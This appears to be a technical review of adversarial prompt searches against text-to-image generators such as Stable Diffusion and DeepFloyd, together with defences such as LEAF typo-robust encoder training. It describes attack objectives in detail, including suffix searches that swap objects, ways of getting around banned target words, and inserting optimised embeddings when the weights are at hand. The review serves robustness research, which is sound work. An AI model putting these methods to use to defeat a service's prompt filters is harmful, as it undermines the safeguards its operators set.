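In *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*, Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested word order much more thoroughly. They wrote 400 prompts such as "a cat and a dog" using 17 animals, then swapped the order of the animals and reused the same seeds. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew only the first-named animal in 46% of the pictures and only the second in 20%. After the swap, the animal now named first still appeared alone more often, in 47% of the pictures against 21.75% for the second. They counted the animals with an object detector, and its results matched human judgments on 81% of a set of 400 pictures.

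The swap changed only the order, so order itself makes a difference. Chen and colleagues think this is because the second animal's vector absorbs some of the first, while the first animal's vector contains nothing of the second. They tested this by changing some of the vectors before denoising. "Blends" includes pictures that show both a blend and a separate animal.

| Change to the text vectors | Both animals | Only the first | Only the second | Blends |
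|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.25% | 46.00% | 20.00% | 20.25% |
| Second noun's vector taken from a prompt of its own | 7.00% | 44.00% | 30.25% | 17.25% |
| First noun masked | 2.75% | 3.00% | 82.00% | 9.00% |
| Second noun masked | 0.50% | 89.00% | 1.75% | 4.25% |
| All words masked | 3.00% | 33.25% | 42.00% | 17.75% |

Giving the second animal a clean vector reduced the first one's advantage but didn't remove it, so the mixing is probably part of the cause. Chen and colleagues overstate the result when they call the two animals' chances nearly equal.

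They also argue that information about the first noun builds up through the rest of the prompt, but the last row of the table doesn't support that. When only the start and end tokens were left, the second animal appeared alone slightly more often than the first. This may help explain why Liu and colleagues found that CLIP-based generators favour the last word of a prompt. The noun vectors seem to make the first animal more likely to appear, while the end tokens make the last one slightly more likely.

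In ATM's short prompts, the wanted object usually comes first and the added noun second. According to Chen and colleagues' results, the first position favors the wanted object, so ATM has to find nouns strong enough to overcome that advantage.

The type of text encoder also matters. *Diffusion Lens* (2024) generates images from a text encoder's intermediate layers. In Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder, the first noun tends to appear at an earlier layer than the second, regardless of grammar. In DeepFloyd's T5 encoder, grammar has more influence than word order. In 11.9% of DeepFloyd cases, the object that appeared first was replaced by the other at a later layer, so an object can disappear before denoising starts.

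### A token that nobody can type

Liu and colleagues used SAGE to test how much damage one token could do if it didn't have to be a real word. They added an embedding of zeros to the end of "A photo of a cat" and adjusted it for up to 250 rounds. In one version, the search also rewarded pictures of a chosen target, such as a car.

People confirmed that 87.5% of the searches for token embeddings on Stable Diffusion 2.1 passed the 80% failure threshold. The successful embeddings caused failures in 86.7% of pictures on average, while randomly chosen embeddings never reached the threshold. DeepFloyd did little better, with 84.2% of searches succeeding, so its T5 text encoder didn't prevent this kind of attack.

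Some embeddings worked on many prompts. An embedding that made the model draw a given target instead of a cat could also make it draw that target instead of other objects, and could do so in sentences with a different structure. The ordinary word "car" has a much weaker effect. When Liu and colleagues added it to "A photo of a cat", the pictures often showed both a cat and a car.

They emphasise that the embeddings have little effect on CLIP similarity. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the similarity between the prompts with and without the extra token averaged 0.698. This suggests that the prompts are related, but it isn't unusually high. Du and colleagues measured 0.69 for short prompts with random changes, although the two studies may have used different CLIP models. The cat-to-car example is only slightly higher, at 0.742.

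If the embedding enters before the text encoder, the vector for "cat" doesn't change, because the new token comes after it. The end tokens can all change, and Yi and colleagues' swaps suggest that this could be enough to override the noun. It isn't entirely clear from the notation in Liu and colleagues' paper whether the search changes the encoder's input or its output.

In either case, the embedding needn't match anything a user could type. A typed prompt can only select from the roughly 50,000 entries in CLIP's vocabulary, while the search can set each number in the embedding to any value between −2.5 and 2.5. Even if an embedding had 1,000 numbers and each could take only two values, there would be about $10^{301}$ possibilities. Liu and colleagues found that their embeddings usually lie far from those of real words, so replacing one with its nearest word could change it enough to remove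 the effect. Someone with the model's weights can avoid this by inserting the numbers directly.

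## Why is swapping two objects easier in one direction than in the other?

Shahgir and colleagues looked for strings of ordinary tokens that make Stable Diffusion 2.1 replace one object with another. For example, they added five tokens to the end of "A horse swimming in a lake" to get a picture of a swan. They also tried to turn the swan into a horse. Nine of ten searches succeeded in the first direction, but none of ten succeeded in the reverse.

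Many, but not all, of the other pairs were also lopsided. For a man and a woman reading in a library, seven out of ten searches worked in one direction and five in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For a dragon and a knight next to a treasure chest, the searches failed in both directions.

### How the search works

Suppose $x_S$ is the original text, $x_T$ is the same text with the target object in it, and $x$ is the original text plus the suffix. The search tries to maximise

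$$S(x)=\cos\bigl(H(x_T),H(x)\bigr)-\cos\bigl(H(x_S),H(x)\bigr)$$

$H$ joins all 77 vectors from the text encoder into one long vector. The score is the cosine of $H(x)$ with the target minus its cosine with the original. If these are 0.80 and 0.90, the score is −0.10. A suffix that changes them to 0.88 and 0.82 raises the score to 0.06. Because of the subtraction, a suffix can raise the score by moving $H(x)$ away from the original text as well as towards the target.

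The suffix, like any words added at the end of a prompt, leaves the earlier vectors unchanged, including the one for "swan". Only the vectors for the suffix and the padding after it can change, and these make up about 70 of the 77.

Both versions of the search are based on greedy coordinate gradient. The single-token version changes one token at a time, while the multiple-token version starts by replacing all five, then gradually lowers each token's chance of being replaced to 25%.

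The main test used 50 hand-made pairs of sentences in both directions, for 100 combinations of original and target. Shahgir and colleagues also used 1,000 pairs from COCO captions, but the figures here are for the hand-made set. They ran each search ten times per combination and made five pictures with each suffix. A suffix succeeded if InstructBLIP matched at least three of the five pictures to the target text. A picture with both objects counted as a failure.

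The single-token version succeeded in 24.4% of its 1,000 searches and the multiple-token version in 26.4%. This difference is small enough to be due to chance, although Shahgir and colleagues conclude that changing several tokens works better.

The comparison also puts the single-token version at a disadvantage. With five positions and five shortlisted tokens for each, only 25 single changes are possible in a round. The program draws 512 prompts from those 25, so it tests each one about 20 times. The multiple-token version has 3,125 possible combinations when it replaces all five tokens. The single-token version did almost as well with far fewer different prompts, and it could have skipped most of its computation by testing each prompt only once.

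### Three possible explanations

The simplest explanation is that Stable Diffusion has trouble drawing some of the targets even when the prompt asks for them directly. Shahgir and colleagues measured this with the base success rate, using 64 pictures per prompt:

$$\mathrm{BSR}=\frac{\text{pictures that match the target text}}{\text{pictures made from the target text}}$$

This rate limits what an attack can achieve. Suppose a suffix works perfectly, so the encoder produces the same output as it does for the target text. If the generator draws that target correctly 60% of the time, at least three of five pictures will be correct only 68% of the time. At a base rate of 30%, the figure drops to 16%.

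Another possibility is that the search is easier when the target text describes a more natural scene than the original. A swan in a lake is more usual than a horse in one. To measure naturalness, Shahgir and colleagues used perplexity, which is lower when a language model finds a text more predictable:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Bigl(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Bigr),\qquad \Delta_1=\mathrm{PPL}(x_T)-\mathrm{PPL}(x_S)$$

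If every word had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. A negative $\Delta_1$ means the target text is more predictable than the original. The probabilities came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

The third measure uses the image generator's own text encoder. Shahgir and colleagues replaced the object with a padding token to get a baseline text $x_B$, which is roughly "A ___ swimming in a lake". They then compared both texts with this baseline:

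$$\Delta_2=\cos\bigl(H(x_T),H(x_B)\bigr)-\cos\bigl(H(x_S),H(x_B)\bigr)$$

They call this the "baseline distance difference". It shows whether "swan" or "horse" changes the encoding of the sentence more.

### What predicts a successful swap?

Perplexity had almost no correlation with the success rate (0.05, or −0.06 when calculated from ranks). With 100 combinations, this rules out a strong relation but not a weak one. Perhaps a language model is poorly suited to predicting this, since it learned which sentences people write, while the image generator learned from pictures and their captions.

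Attack success had a weak positive correlation with the base success rate and a moderate correlation with $\Delta_2$. Searches succeeded more often when $\Delta_2$ was negative (40%) than when it was zero or above (12%).

Swapping the original and the target reverses the sign of $\Delta_2$, so each pair of sentences contributes one direction to each group. Both groups therefore contain the same objects and scenes, which makes the comparison stronger. The 28-point difference is the average gap between the direction that $\Delta_2$ favours and its reverse.

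Combining the two measures gives a better prediction. The table shows the average success rate, with the number of combinations in brackets. A base success rate of at least 90% counts as high.

| Base success rate of the target | $\Delta_2$ | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Negative | 60.0% (27) | 55.3% (19) |
| High | Zero or positive | 17.2% (31) | 25.0% (24) |
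| Low | Negative | 17.4% (23) | 11.9% (31) |
| Low | Zero or positive | 4.7% (19) | 6.2% (26) |

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the top row covers about a quarter of the combinations but 61% of the successful searches. The same pattern appears on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has a different text encoder, so the result is less likely to be an accident of one model. However, there are only 50 pairs of sentences, and the 60% is an average that could include pairs that nearly always work and pairs that rarely do.

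The difficulty of drawing the target can't explain the effect of $\Delta_2$. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, slightly fewer targets had a high base rate in the favoured directions (27 of 50) than in the unfavoured ones (31 of 50), but the favoured directions succeeded more than three times as often.

It's less clear what a negative $\Delta_2$ means. By the formula, the target text is *less* similar to the baseline than the original text is. A suffix would then work best when the target is a distinctive word and the original is a bland one that barely changes the sentence. But the measure's name refers to distance, which falls as cosine similarity rises. If Shahgir and colleagues calculated distances, a negative value would mean the target is *closer* to the baseline, so the attack would work best when the target is what the rest of the sentence already suggests.

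Their examples don't settle the question. They report that turning a human dancing in the rain into a robot is easier than the reverse. This fits the formula as written, since "robot" is presumably the more distinctive word. The horse and the swan seem to fit the other interpretation better, because swimming in a lake already suggests a swan. But these are guesses about how CLIP encodes the sentences. Publishing $\Delta_2$ for each pair would settle it.

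### When the suffix names the target

Shahgir and colleagues acknowledge that the suffixes often contain words close in meaning to the target. Some contain the target itself. To turn a guitar in a music store into a piano, the search added "serendipity upright three bank piano". With "piano" in the prompt, a picture of a piano is unsurprising. The only real failure is the missing guitar, which resembles the objects that disappeared when ATM added another noun.

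Banning the target word doesn't help much, because the search works about as well without it. When the search couldn't use "castle", it found "palace", "chateau" and "fort", or split the word into pieces, such as "cast le" and "ca st le".

The results did change under a stricter ban, when Shahgir and colleagues limited the suffix to five single characters, as Zhuang and colleagues had done. These suffixes could still remove objects, such as the flower from "a bee sitting on a flower", but they couldn't replace the flower with a leaf. Shahgir and colleagues suspect that such characters can disturb the encoding but can't add information to it. Adding a specific new object therefore seems to require meaningful tokens.

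This makes many of the successes less impressive but the failures more interesting. The search for a horse could use the word "horse", and all ten attempts still failed. A useful test would be to add the target's name to the prompt without any search. If "A horse swimming in a lake swan" usually gives a swan and "A swan swimming in a lake horse" doesn't give a horse, then the asymmetry comes mostly from which of two named objects the model tends to draw, rather than from the suffixes the search finds.

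Reporting the final value of $S(x)$ for the failed searches would also help. A low score would mean that the search hadn't found a suffix that moved the encoding far enough, while a high score would mean that the generator drew something else even though the encoding had moved towards the horse.

Colours were especially hard to change. All attempts to turn a red car blue failed, and swapping a white swan for a black one rarely worked. Other descriptions were easier, such as changing a sapling into a towering tree or a roaring lion into a sleeping one, at least in one direction. Colours may be harder because "blue" at the end of a prompt isn't attached to any object, while "red" still comes right before "car". Shahariar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Parts of Speech*, later studied swaps of different kinds of words in more detail.

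### Swaps without the obvious words

*Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* makes it harder for a prompt to name the target. Before each search, the program bans the tokens of the ten words most closely related to the target, along with any tokens that aren't English. The search then works like PEZ with the remaining tokens. It looks for a prompt whose CLIP vector matches those of ten reference pictures of the target.

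The experiment used 100 prompts, such as "A carton rests quietly on the kitchen shelf", and ten unrelated targets, including a cock, a pizza, a tractor and a vampire. The search could add five words to the end of a prompt or keep its nouns and replace other words. A CLIP classifier labelled the pictures.

| Search | Pictures that show the target | Prompts with at least one such picture in ten |
|---|---|---|
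| None | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Five words added | 17.9% | 35.1% |
| Words replaced | 25.7% | 44.8% |

The paper defines the measure in the right-hand column loosely, but the measure rises with the number of pictures, so it evidently counts a prompt as successful after one hit. That's much easier to achieve than the three hits out of five that Shahgir and colleagues require.

The ban didn't remove every hint. One successful prompt, "A carton pollo quietly on the kitchen shelf", produced a cock, and "pollo" is Spanish for chicken. "Pepperoni" led to a pizza, "deere" to a tractor (after the manufacturer John Deere), and "spitfire" to a warplane. Most people would make the same connections, so these words still indicate what to draw, only less directly.

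They do show that Stable Diffusion has learned associations beyond the names of objects. "Deere" doesn't mean tractor, but the two presumably often appear together in captions and pictures. This is more direct evidence of a particular association than $\Delta_2$, which reduces everything the encoder has learned about a sentence to one number.

The text encoder's classification again predicted much of the outcome. Of the prompts it classified as the target category, 66.9% produced the target at least once in ten pictures, compared with 21.8% of all prompts. The other third never did, possibly because the denoising network followed the original words, or because the target matched the prompt only weakly, though better than the other categories did.

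When the attack worked, the target often took shape very early. In the paper's check of successful prompts with one added word, a person could recognise the target in the first heat map of the first denoising step in 83.6% of cases. That fits the earlier evidence that the first steps fix an image's overall shape. But the check left out failed prompts, so it doesn't show how well the first heat map predicts success.

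The paper also tries to change a picture's style to animation, oil painting, sketch or watercolour while keeping the object. To protect the object, the program penalises changes to the parts of the CLIP vector that represent it. It finds those parts much as Zhuang and colleagues did for objects they wanted to erase. With five added words, the target style appeared in 10.5% of pictures, up from 3.7% without an attack. Removing the penalty raised this to 39.3% but lowered the share of pictures that still showed the original object from 87.8% to 71.4%.

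A suffix that changes the style strongly also tends to damage the object. CLIP may store the two in overlapping parts of its vector, or the protection may leave the search too few options. Either way, it's hard for a suffix to change only one thing in a picture, which an object swap also requires.

These searches went only one way, from ordinary prompts to a fixed list of targets, so they can't show whether turning a carton into a cock is easier than the reverse.

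### Is it the swan or the lake?

Shahgir and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to a bias in the model, which they think may come from its training data. As further evidence, they replaced the object in prompts with a padding token and found that Stable Diffusion generated some objects more often than others. They didn't compare these frequencies with how often each object appears in the training captions.

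That comparison would also need care, because its prompts would be worded differently from the training captions. *The bias amplification paradox in text to image generation* (2024) reports that such differences can make a generator appear to exaggerate a bias in its training data. For example, captions often state a person's gender, while the test prompts don't. Most of the apparent exaggeration disappeared once the study corrected for these differences. A sentence with a padding token in place of the noun is even less like an ordinary caption than those test prompts were.

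The swan might replace the horse more easily than the reverse because the word "swan" strongly affects the encoder's output, or because the lake already suggests a swan. To test this, researchers could put both animals in a scene that suits a horse, such as galloping across a field, and run the search in both directions. If the swan still replaced the horse more easily, the word would be the more likely cause, but if the horse now replaced the swan more easily, the scene would be.

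Such an experiment should also check whether the judge, InstructBLIP, has the same bias. Its answers usually matched people's, but it might more readily identify a blurry white animal in a lake as a swan than as a horse. This bias is unlikely to turn a tie into nine successes against none, but it could exaggerate smaller differences.

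## Do the failures carry over to newer models, and can they be repaired?

A prompt that makes Stable Diffusion 1.4 leave out the cat might produce a correct image on a newer generator, but the same search might still find a different prompt that makes the newer generator fail. Running the old prompt on the new model tests only whether that prompt still causes a failure. Researchers would have to repeat the search on the new model to learn whether it still finds failures.

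Du and colleagues ran what they say is a random selection of ATM's prompts on Midjourney and DALL-E 2. They published pictures that they present as failures, such as Midjourney's for "a photo of a zebra and a giraffe" and DALL-E 2's for "a photo of a silver salmon and a feather". But they don't report how many prompts they tried or what share failed, so the pictures show only that some prompts carry over. Some of the long prompts had also changed in meaning. A description of an artichoke became one of "A large, thin artichoke crab", so a generator that draws a crab from it has followed much of the prompt.

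The earlier comparison with DeepFloyd gives a better idea of how often prompts carry over. Prompts that were apparently found by searching Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed on DeepFloyd only about a quarter to half of the time.

Du and colleagues also compared two samplers, the procedures that carry out the denoising steps. ATM succeeded on 81.2% of long prompts with one sampler and 76.5% with the other. The average similarity between the new and original prompts was 0.84 with the first sampler and 0.88 with the second, so the two sets of new prompts must have been different. This suggests that ATM ran a new search for each sampler, although Du and colleagues call the result transferability. The result supports the claim about the search, but only within a single generator.

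Wang and colleagues say that DPO-Diff gave similar results on Stable Diffusion 2 and 2.1, but they give no figures and don't say whether they reused the old prompts. They tested only improved prompts on SDXL, so their results don't show whether the attack works on that model. SAGE provides the best evidence that a search can succeed on different generators. It found failing prompts in more than half of its searches on both Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd.

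### What newer generators still get wrong

All of those generators date from 2023 or earlier. Most of the evidence about newer ones comes from fixed sets of test prompts, which show which older problems remain but not how easily a search would find a failure.

Newer models handle simple requests much better. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that the best score on GenEval rose from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90 for recent models. This may understate the progress, since the audit in *EPIC* found that most of the failures GenEval reported for one system were scoring mistakes. On a broader test, *UniGenBench++* (2025), FLUX-Pro-1.1-Ultra scores 70.46 out of 100, while the newer FLUX-2-Pro scores 88.35 and Google's Nano Banana Pro 92.72.

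Newer models still have trouble with harder spatial requests. *SpatialReward* (2026) reports an average of 0.84 for OpenAI's GPT Image 1 on simple checks of objects, numbers, positions and colours, but only 0.37 on a new, harder test. That test covers complex arrangements, depth, the direction each object faces, and the placement of text. A survey, *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), also names counting and precise positioning as the weakest areas of even the best models.

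Hu and colleagues wrote 801 prompts, with help from AI, meant to be as hard as possible. One is for a picture of a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the picture met every requirement.

| Generator | All tasks | Quantity and precision | Spatial and 3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 10.7 |
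| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2 | 5.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 17.1 | 11.2 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 3.5 | 1.4 | 5.6 |

These scores come from deliberately difficult prompts, so they don't mean that Nano Banana Pro fails three quarters of ordinary requests. The comparison between generators is also slightly uneven, because the scoring program leaves out any picture in which it can't reliably locate the objects. Still, OpenAI's generators improved with each release, while the two open FLUX models got the same overall score.

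Newer results on viewpoint are harder to compare with the older ones. Hu and colleagues include drawings in three-point perspective, and *SpatialReward* checks which way objects face, but neither repeats SAGE's requests for a view from below, so it's unclear how often a current generator would still draw the cat's face from the front.

### Counting past ten

The evidence on counting is more detailed. In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested five open generators with prompts such as "a photo of twelve [objects]". They changed only the number and kept the starting noise the same. People who didn't know what the prompt asked for then counted the objects.

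Besides exact counts, Yue and Vance measured how often the larger of two requested numbers produced more objects, leaving out ties. A generator that always produced more objects for the larger number would score 1, and one whose output didn't depend on the number would score about 0.5.

| Generator | Text encoder | Requests for 2–8 | Requests for 12–25 | Exact for 12–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | CLIP | 0.89 | 0.65 | 3% |
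| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | CLIP and T5 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | T5 and CLIP | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | Language model | 0.89 | 0.73 | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | Vision-language model | 0.99 | 0.78 | 21% |

All five models follow small numbers fairly well, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev mostly fail to follow numbers above ten. When prompted for thirty objects, FLUX.1-dev typically drew one or two.

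FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image still loosely follow the requested number. Yue and Vance simulated an artist who understands the request but estimates badly. For requests of 12 to 25, this artist scored between 0.72 and 0.80 but gave the exact count only 5% to 7% of the time, so a low rate of exact counts doesn't prove that a generator ignores the number.

Adding T5 evidently doesn't solve the problem, since SDXL, which uses only CLIP, did no worse than the two generators with T5. The generators with language-model encoders did best, but they also differ in other ways. The test used only 16 kinds of object and one seed, so the uncertainty ranges are wide. SDXL's score also depended on the choice of objects, rising from 0.65 to 0.78 on objects that Yue and Vance had screened for standing apart from each other.

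In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the text encoder passes on the number in the prompt. Yue and Vance could read large numbers from the text vectors in the right order, and changing the number affected the first denoising steps. But a larger number didn't reliably produce more objects, even after they amplified its signal or trained the generator on pictures with known counts.

They also changed "a photo of" to "a photograph of", which shouldn't affect the count. The results below are for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. An automatic detector counted the objects, and the factors are converted from Yue and Vance's logarithms.

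| Change to the prompt | Typical change in count, requests for 2, 4 or 8 | Requests for 12, 20 or 30 |
|---|---|---|
| A different number | By a factor of 1.9 | By a factor of 1.7 |
| "Photograph" for "photo" | By a factor of 1.2 | By a factor of 1.5 |

For large numbers, this harmless rewording changed the count nearly as much as changing the number did. A search through synonyms would therefore easily find wordings that give the wrong count, but most of these errors wouldn't be caused by the chosen words, because the generator wasn't following the number in the original prompt either.

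The training data may be one reason for these weaknesses. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) examined LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned pictures used to train many generators, and found that the captions rarely combine a number with an object or give the spatial relation between two objects. This could explain why these requests are difficult, but a correlation can't show how much of the problem more examples would fix.

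### When a service rewrites the prompt

Some systems have a language model rewrite the user's prompt before the generator draws anything. If $R$ is the rewriter, a search for adversarial prompts then maximises

$$L\bigl(G(R(s)),\,s_{user}\bigr)$$

instead of $L(G(s),s_{user})$. The search is now testing the rewriter and the generator together. A good rewriter might turn "a cat fighting fish" into "a cat that is fighting a fish" and remove the ambiguity. It might also leave out the cat, in which case the generator would have done nothing wrong.

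Hu and colleagues tested two prompt rewriters with GPT-Image-2.5. PromptEnhancer-32B, a model made for this purpose, hardly changed the overall score. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general language model, more than doubled it, from 14.9 to 33.0.

| Type of task | Original prompts | Rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Working something out before drawing | 6.5 | 55.8 |
| Text in the picture | 30.4 | 62.2 |
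| Quantity and precision | 13.2 | 24.3 |
| Spatial and 3D | 18.4 | 12.5 |

The largest gain came on tasks such as drawing 23 dice that add up to 131. Here the rewriter can presumably choose the numbers, so the generator only has to draw them. Much of the original failure therefore came from the reasoning rather than the drawing.

Clearer wording didn't help the generator put things in the right places. The score for spatial tasks fell, though Hu and colleagues describe the result as a very limited gain. A second score, which gives partial credit, stayed almost the same (34.6 before and 34.3 after). The first score may have fallen partly because the scoring program left out different tasks in the two tests.

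A tester would need to save the rewritten prompt to find out which part failed. If the prompt no longer mentions the cat, the rewriter caused the failure. If the cat is still mentioned, the tester can run the rewritten prompt several times with rewriting switched off, where the service allows this, to measure the generator's failure rate. The tester should also repeat the rewriting, because a language model can rewrite the same prompt differently each time.

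Rewriting also makes gradients harder to use. The rewriter outputs separate words, so the gradient can't pass straight through it to the user's prompt, and commercial services don't provide their models' weights anyway. A search that uses only the finished pictures would still work. Some newer generators are autoregressive, which means they produce a picture piece by piece. DPO-Diff would need a different method for these generators because its shortcut relies on estimating the finished picture from a half-denoised one.

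### Training the text encoder to ignore typos

One way to repair a generator is to make its text encoder less sensitive to small changes. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, did this for CLIP with a method called LEAF. It repeatedly looks for the most damaging typo in a caption and trains the encoder to treat the misspelled caption like the original:

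$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{S_i'}\;\bigl\lVert f_{\text{CLIP}}(S_i)-f_{\theta}(S_i')\bigr\rVert^2$$

Here $S_i$ is a caption, $S_i'$ is the same caption with a typo, $f_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the original encoder, which stays fixed, and $f_\theta$ is the new encoder. Because the new encoder learns to imitate the original, it can replace the original in Stable Diffusion without further training of the denoising network. This avoids a problem with some earlier retrained encoders, which produced vectors the network hadn't been trained to use.

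LEAF finds each typo in two rounds:

1. Put a space at each of 50 random positions in the caption, one at a time, and find the position where it changes the encoder's output most.
2. Try 50 random characters at that position and keep the most damaging one.

In "a brown bear", the first round might select the "e" and the second might replace it with "#", giving "a brown b#ar". Every caption needs exactly 100 tests, whatever its length, so the program can easily process 128 captions together. Processing them took 3.2 seconds, compared with 15.2 and 118.2 seconds for two versions of an older search called Charmer. In a short training run on a small CLIP model, LEAF made the encoder almost as robust as Charmer did.

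The search is only part of the reason the training works. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested a larger encoder on sorting news stories by topic while an attacker changed one character. Training with random typos, which take almost no work to produce, raised its accuracy by 9.9 points, more than half of the 18.7 points gained by training with the full search.

### Keeping "bear" different from "beer"

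A single-character edit can also change a caption's meaning. Without any restriction, the attack turned "bear" into "beer", "stop" into "shop" and "bananas" into "bandanas", and Stable Diffusion then drew what the new captions described.

LEAF therefore rejects typos that create a new English word. This rule also reduces the accuracy lost during training. In one comparison, accuracy at recognising ordinary pictures fell from 74.7% to 65.5% without the rule, but only to 72.6% with it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that training without the rule moved the vectors for different objects closer together. That makes sense, since an encoder that learns to treat "beer" as a misspelling of "bear" becomes worse at telling them apart.

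To test the finished encoders, they attacked captions from COCO and generated pictures from them. They designed a new attack against each encoder, which is a fairer test than reusing typos that had worked on the original. The table shows CLIP similarity between the picture and the original caption, on a scale where ordinary pictures score just over 30.

| Characters changed | Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | With LEAF | SDXL, original | With LEAF |
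|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.50 | 31.00 | 31.90 | 31.80 |
| 1 | 27.53 | 27.96 | 28.33 | 29.37 |
| 2 | 22.96 | 25.23 | 24.65 | 27.14 |
| 4 | 17.42 | 20.25 | 19.07 | 22.45 |

LEAF prevented about a third of the drop in both generators' scores when two characters were changed. With one character changed, it barely helped Stable Diffusion 1.5, and on a second set of captions, Flickr30k, the original encoder scored slightly better (30.72 against 30.37). On correctly spelled COCO captions, LEAF lowered the score by half a point for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a tenth of a point for SDXL. All these scores come from another CLIP model, so they are subject to CLIP's own weaknesses.

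LEAF improved the encoder's output much more than it improved the pictures. After two changes to a caption, the encoder's similarity to the original output was 0.73 with LEAF and 0.33 without it. But the encoder without LEAF gave better pictures after one change than the LEAF encoder did after two (27.53 against 25.23), even though its similarity was lower (0.56 against 0.73). A likely reason is that LEAF trains CLIP's summary vector, while Stable Diffusion uses the separate vectors for each token, which may still change a lot.

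LEAF also doesn't cover all of this report's earlier examples, such as "a cat fighting fish", which contains no typo. Abad Rocamora and colleagues left out attacks that replace whole words because these often change the meaning, as 56.5% of them did in earlier work they cite. There is also little sign that LEAF teaches an encoder how words relate. When the researchers used PEZ's search method to reconstruct captions from their vectors, the method recovered 46.4% of the words with the LEAF-trained encoder, up from 34.4%, but still got most of the word order wrong.

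### Using adversarial prompts as training data

In principle, LEAF could train on DPO-Diff's rewordings instead of typos. But if a rewording paired "Berlin" with "Metropolis", the encoder would learn to treat the two words as equivalent, so people would have to check the rewordings first. Finding the rewordings would also take much more computation than finding typos, because LEAF runs only the text encoder, while DPO-Diff needs thousands of denoising steps for each prompt.

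Wang and colleagues propose training a rewriter like Promptist on DPO-Diff's improved prompts, but they leave this for future work and report no results. These prompts would help with a shortage of training data, because people usually find improved prompts by trial and error.

The plan has some practical difficulties. DPO-Diff improves pictures by adding a negative prompt, so the rewriter would have to learn to write negative prompts instead of rewording the request. It could also learn DPO-Diff's mistakes, such as putting "cat" in the negative prompt for a picture that should contain a cat. And as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a better prompt can't restore spatial relations that the text encoder discards.

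Another kind of repair is to remove a concept from a model. Optimised prompts can also help test whether a concept that developers say they have removed is really gone.

### Repairs that bypass the wording

Many repairs for counting and position errors give the generator more input than text. The survey *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025) describes methods that use a box to mark where each object should go. These can enforce an exact count, but someone or something has to plan the boxes, so the user loses some of the freedom of a text-only prompt. Another method, CountGen, adds a penalty for wrong counts during training.

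Yue and Vance put the count into the starting noise. They made a grid with the requested number of objects, added noise to it, and had Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium generate the picture from that. People found the right number of objects in 59% of the pictures, compared with 4% when only the prompt gave the number. When the prompt gave a different number from the grid, the generator kept the grid's number. When the prompt named a different object, the generator redrew the grid with that object. The repair bypasses the number word and doesn't improve how the generator processes it.

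A language model can draw a picture by writing a program instead of using an image generator. Hu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write the program as a web page. It met every requirement in 40.5% of tasks, compared with 23.9% for Nano Banana Pro, and scored 40.8% on quantity and precision. A program can repeat a shape exactly 35 times with a simple loop. However, Hu and colleagues found the programs' pictures less attractive.
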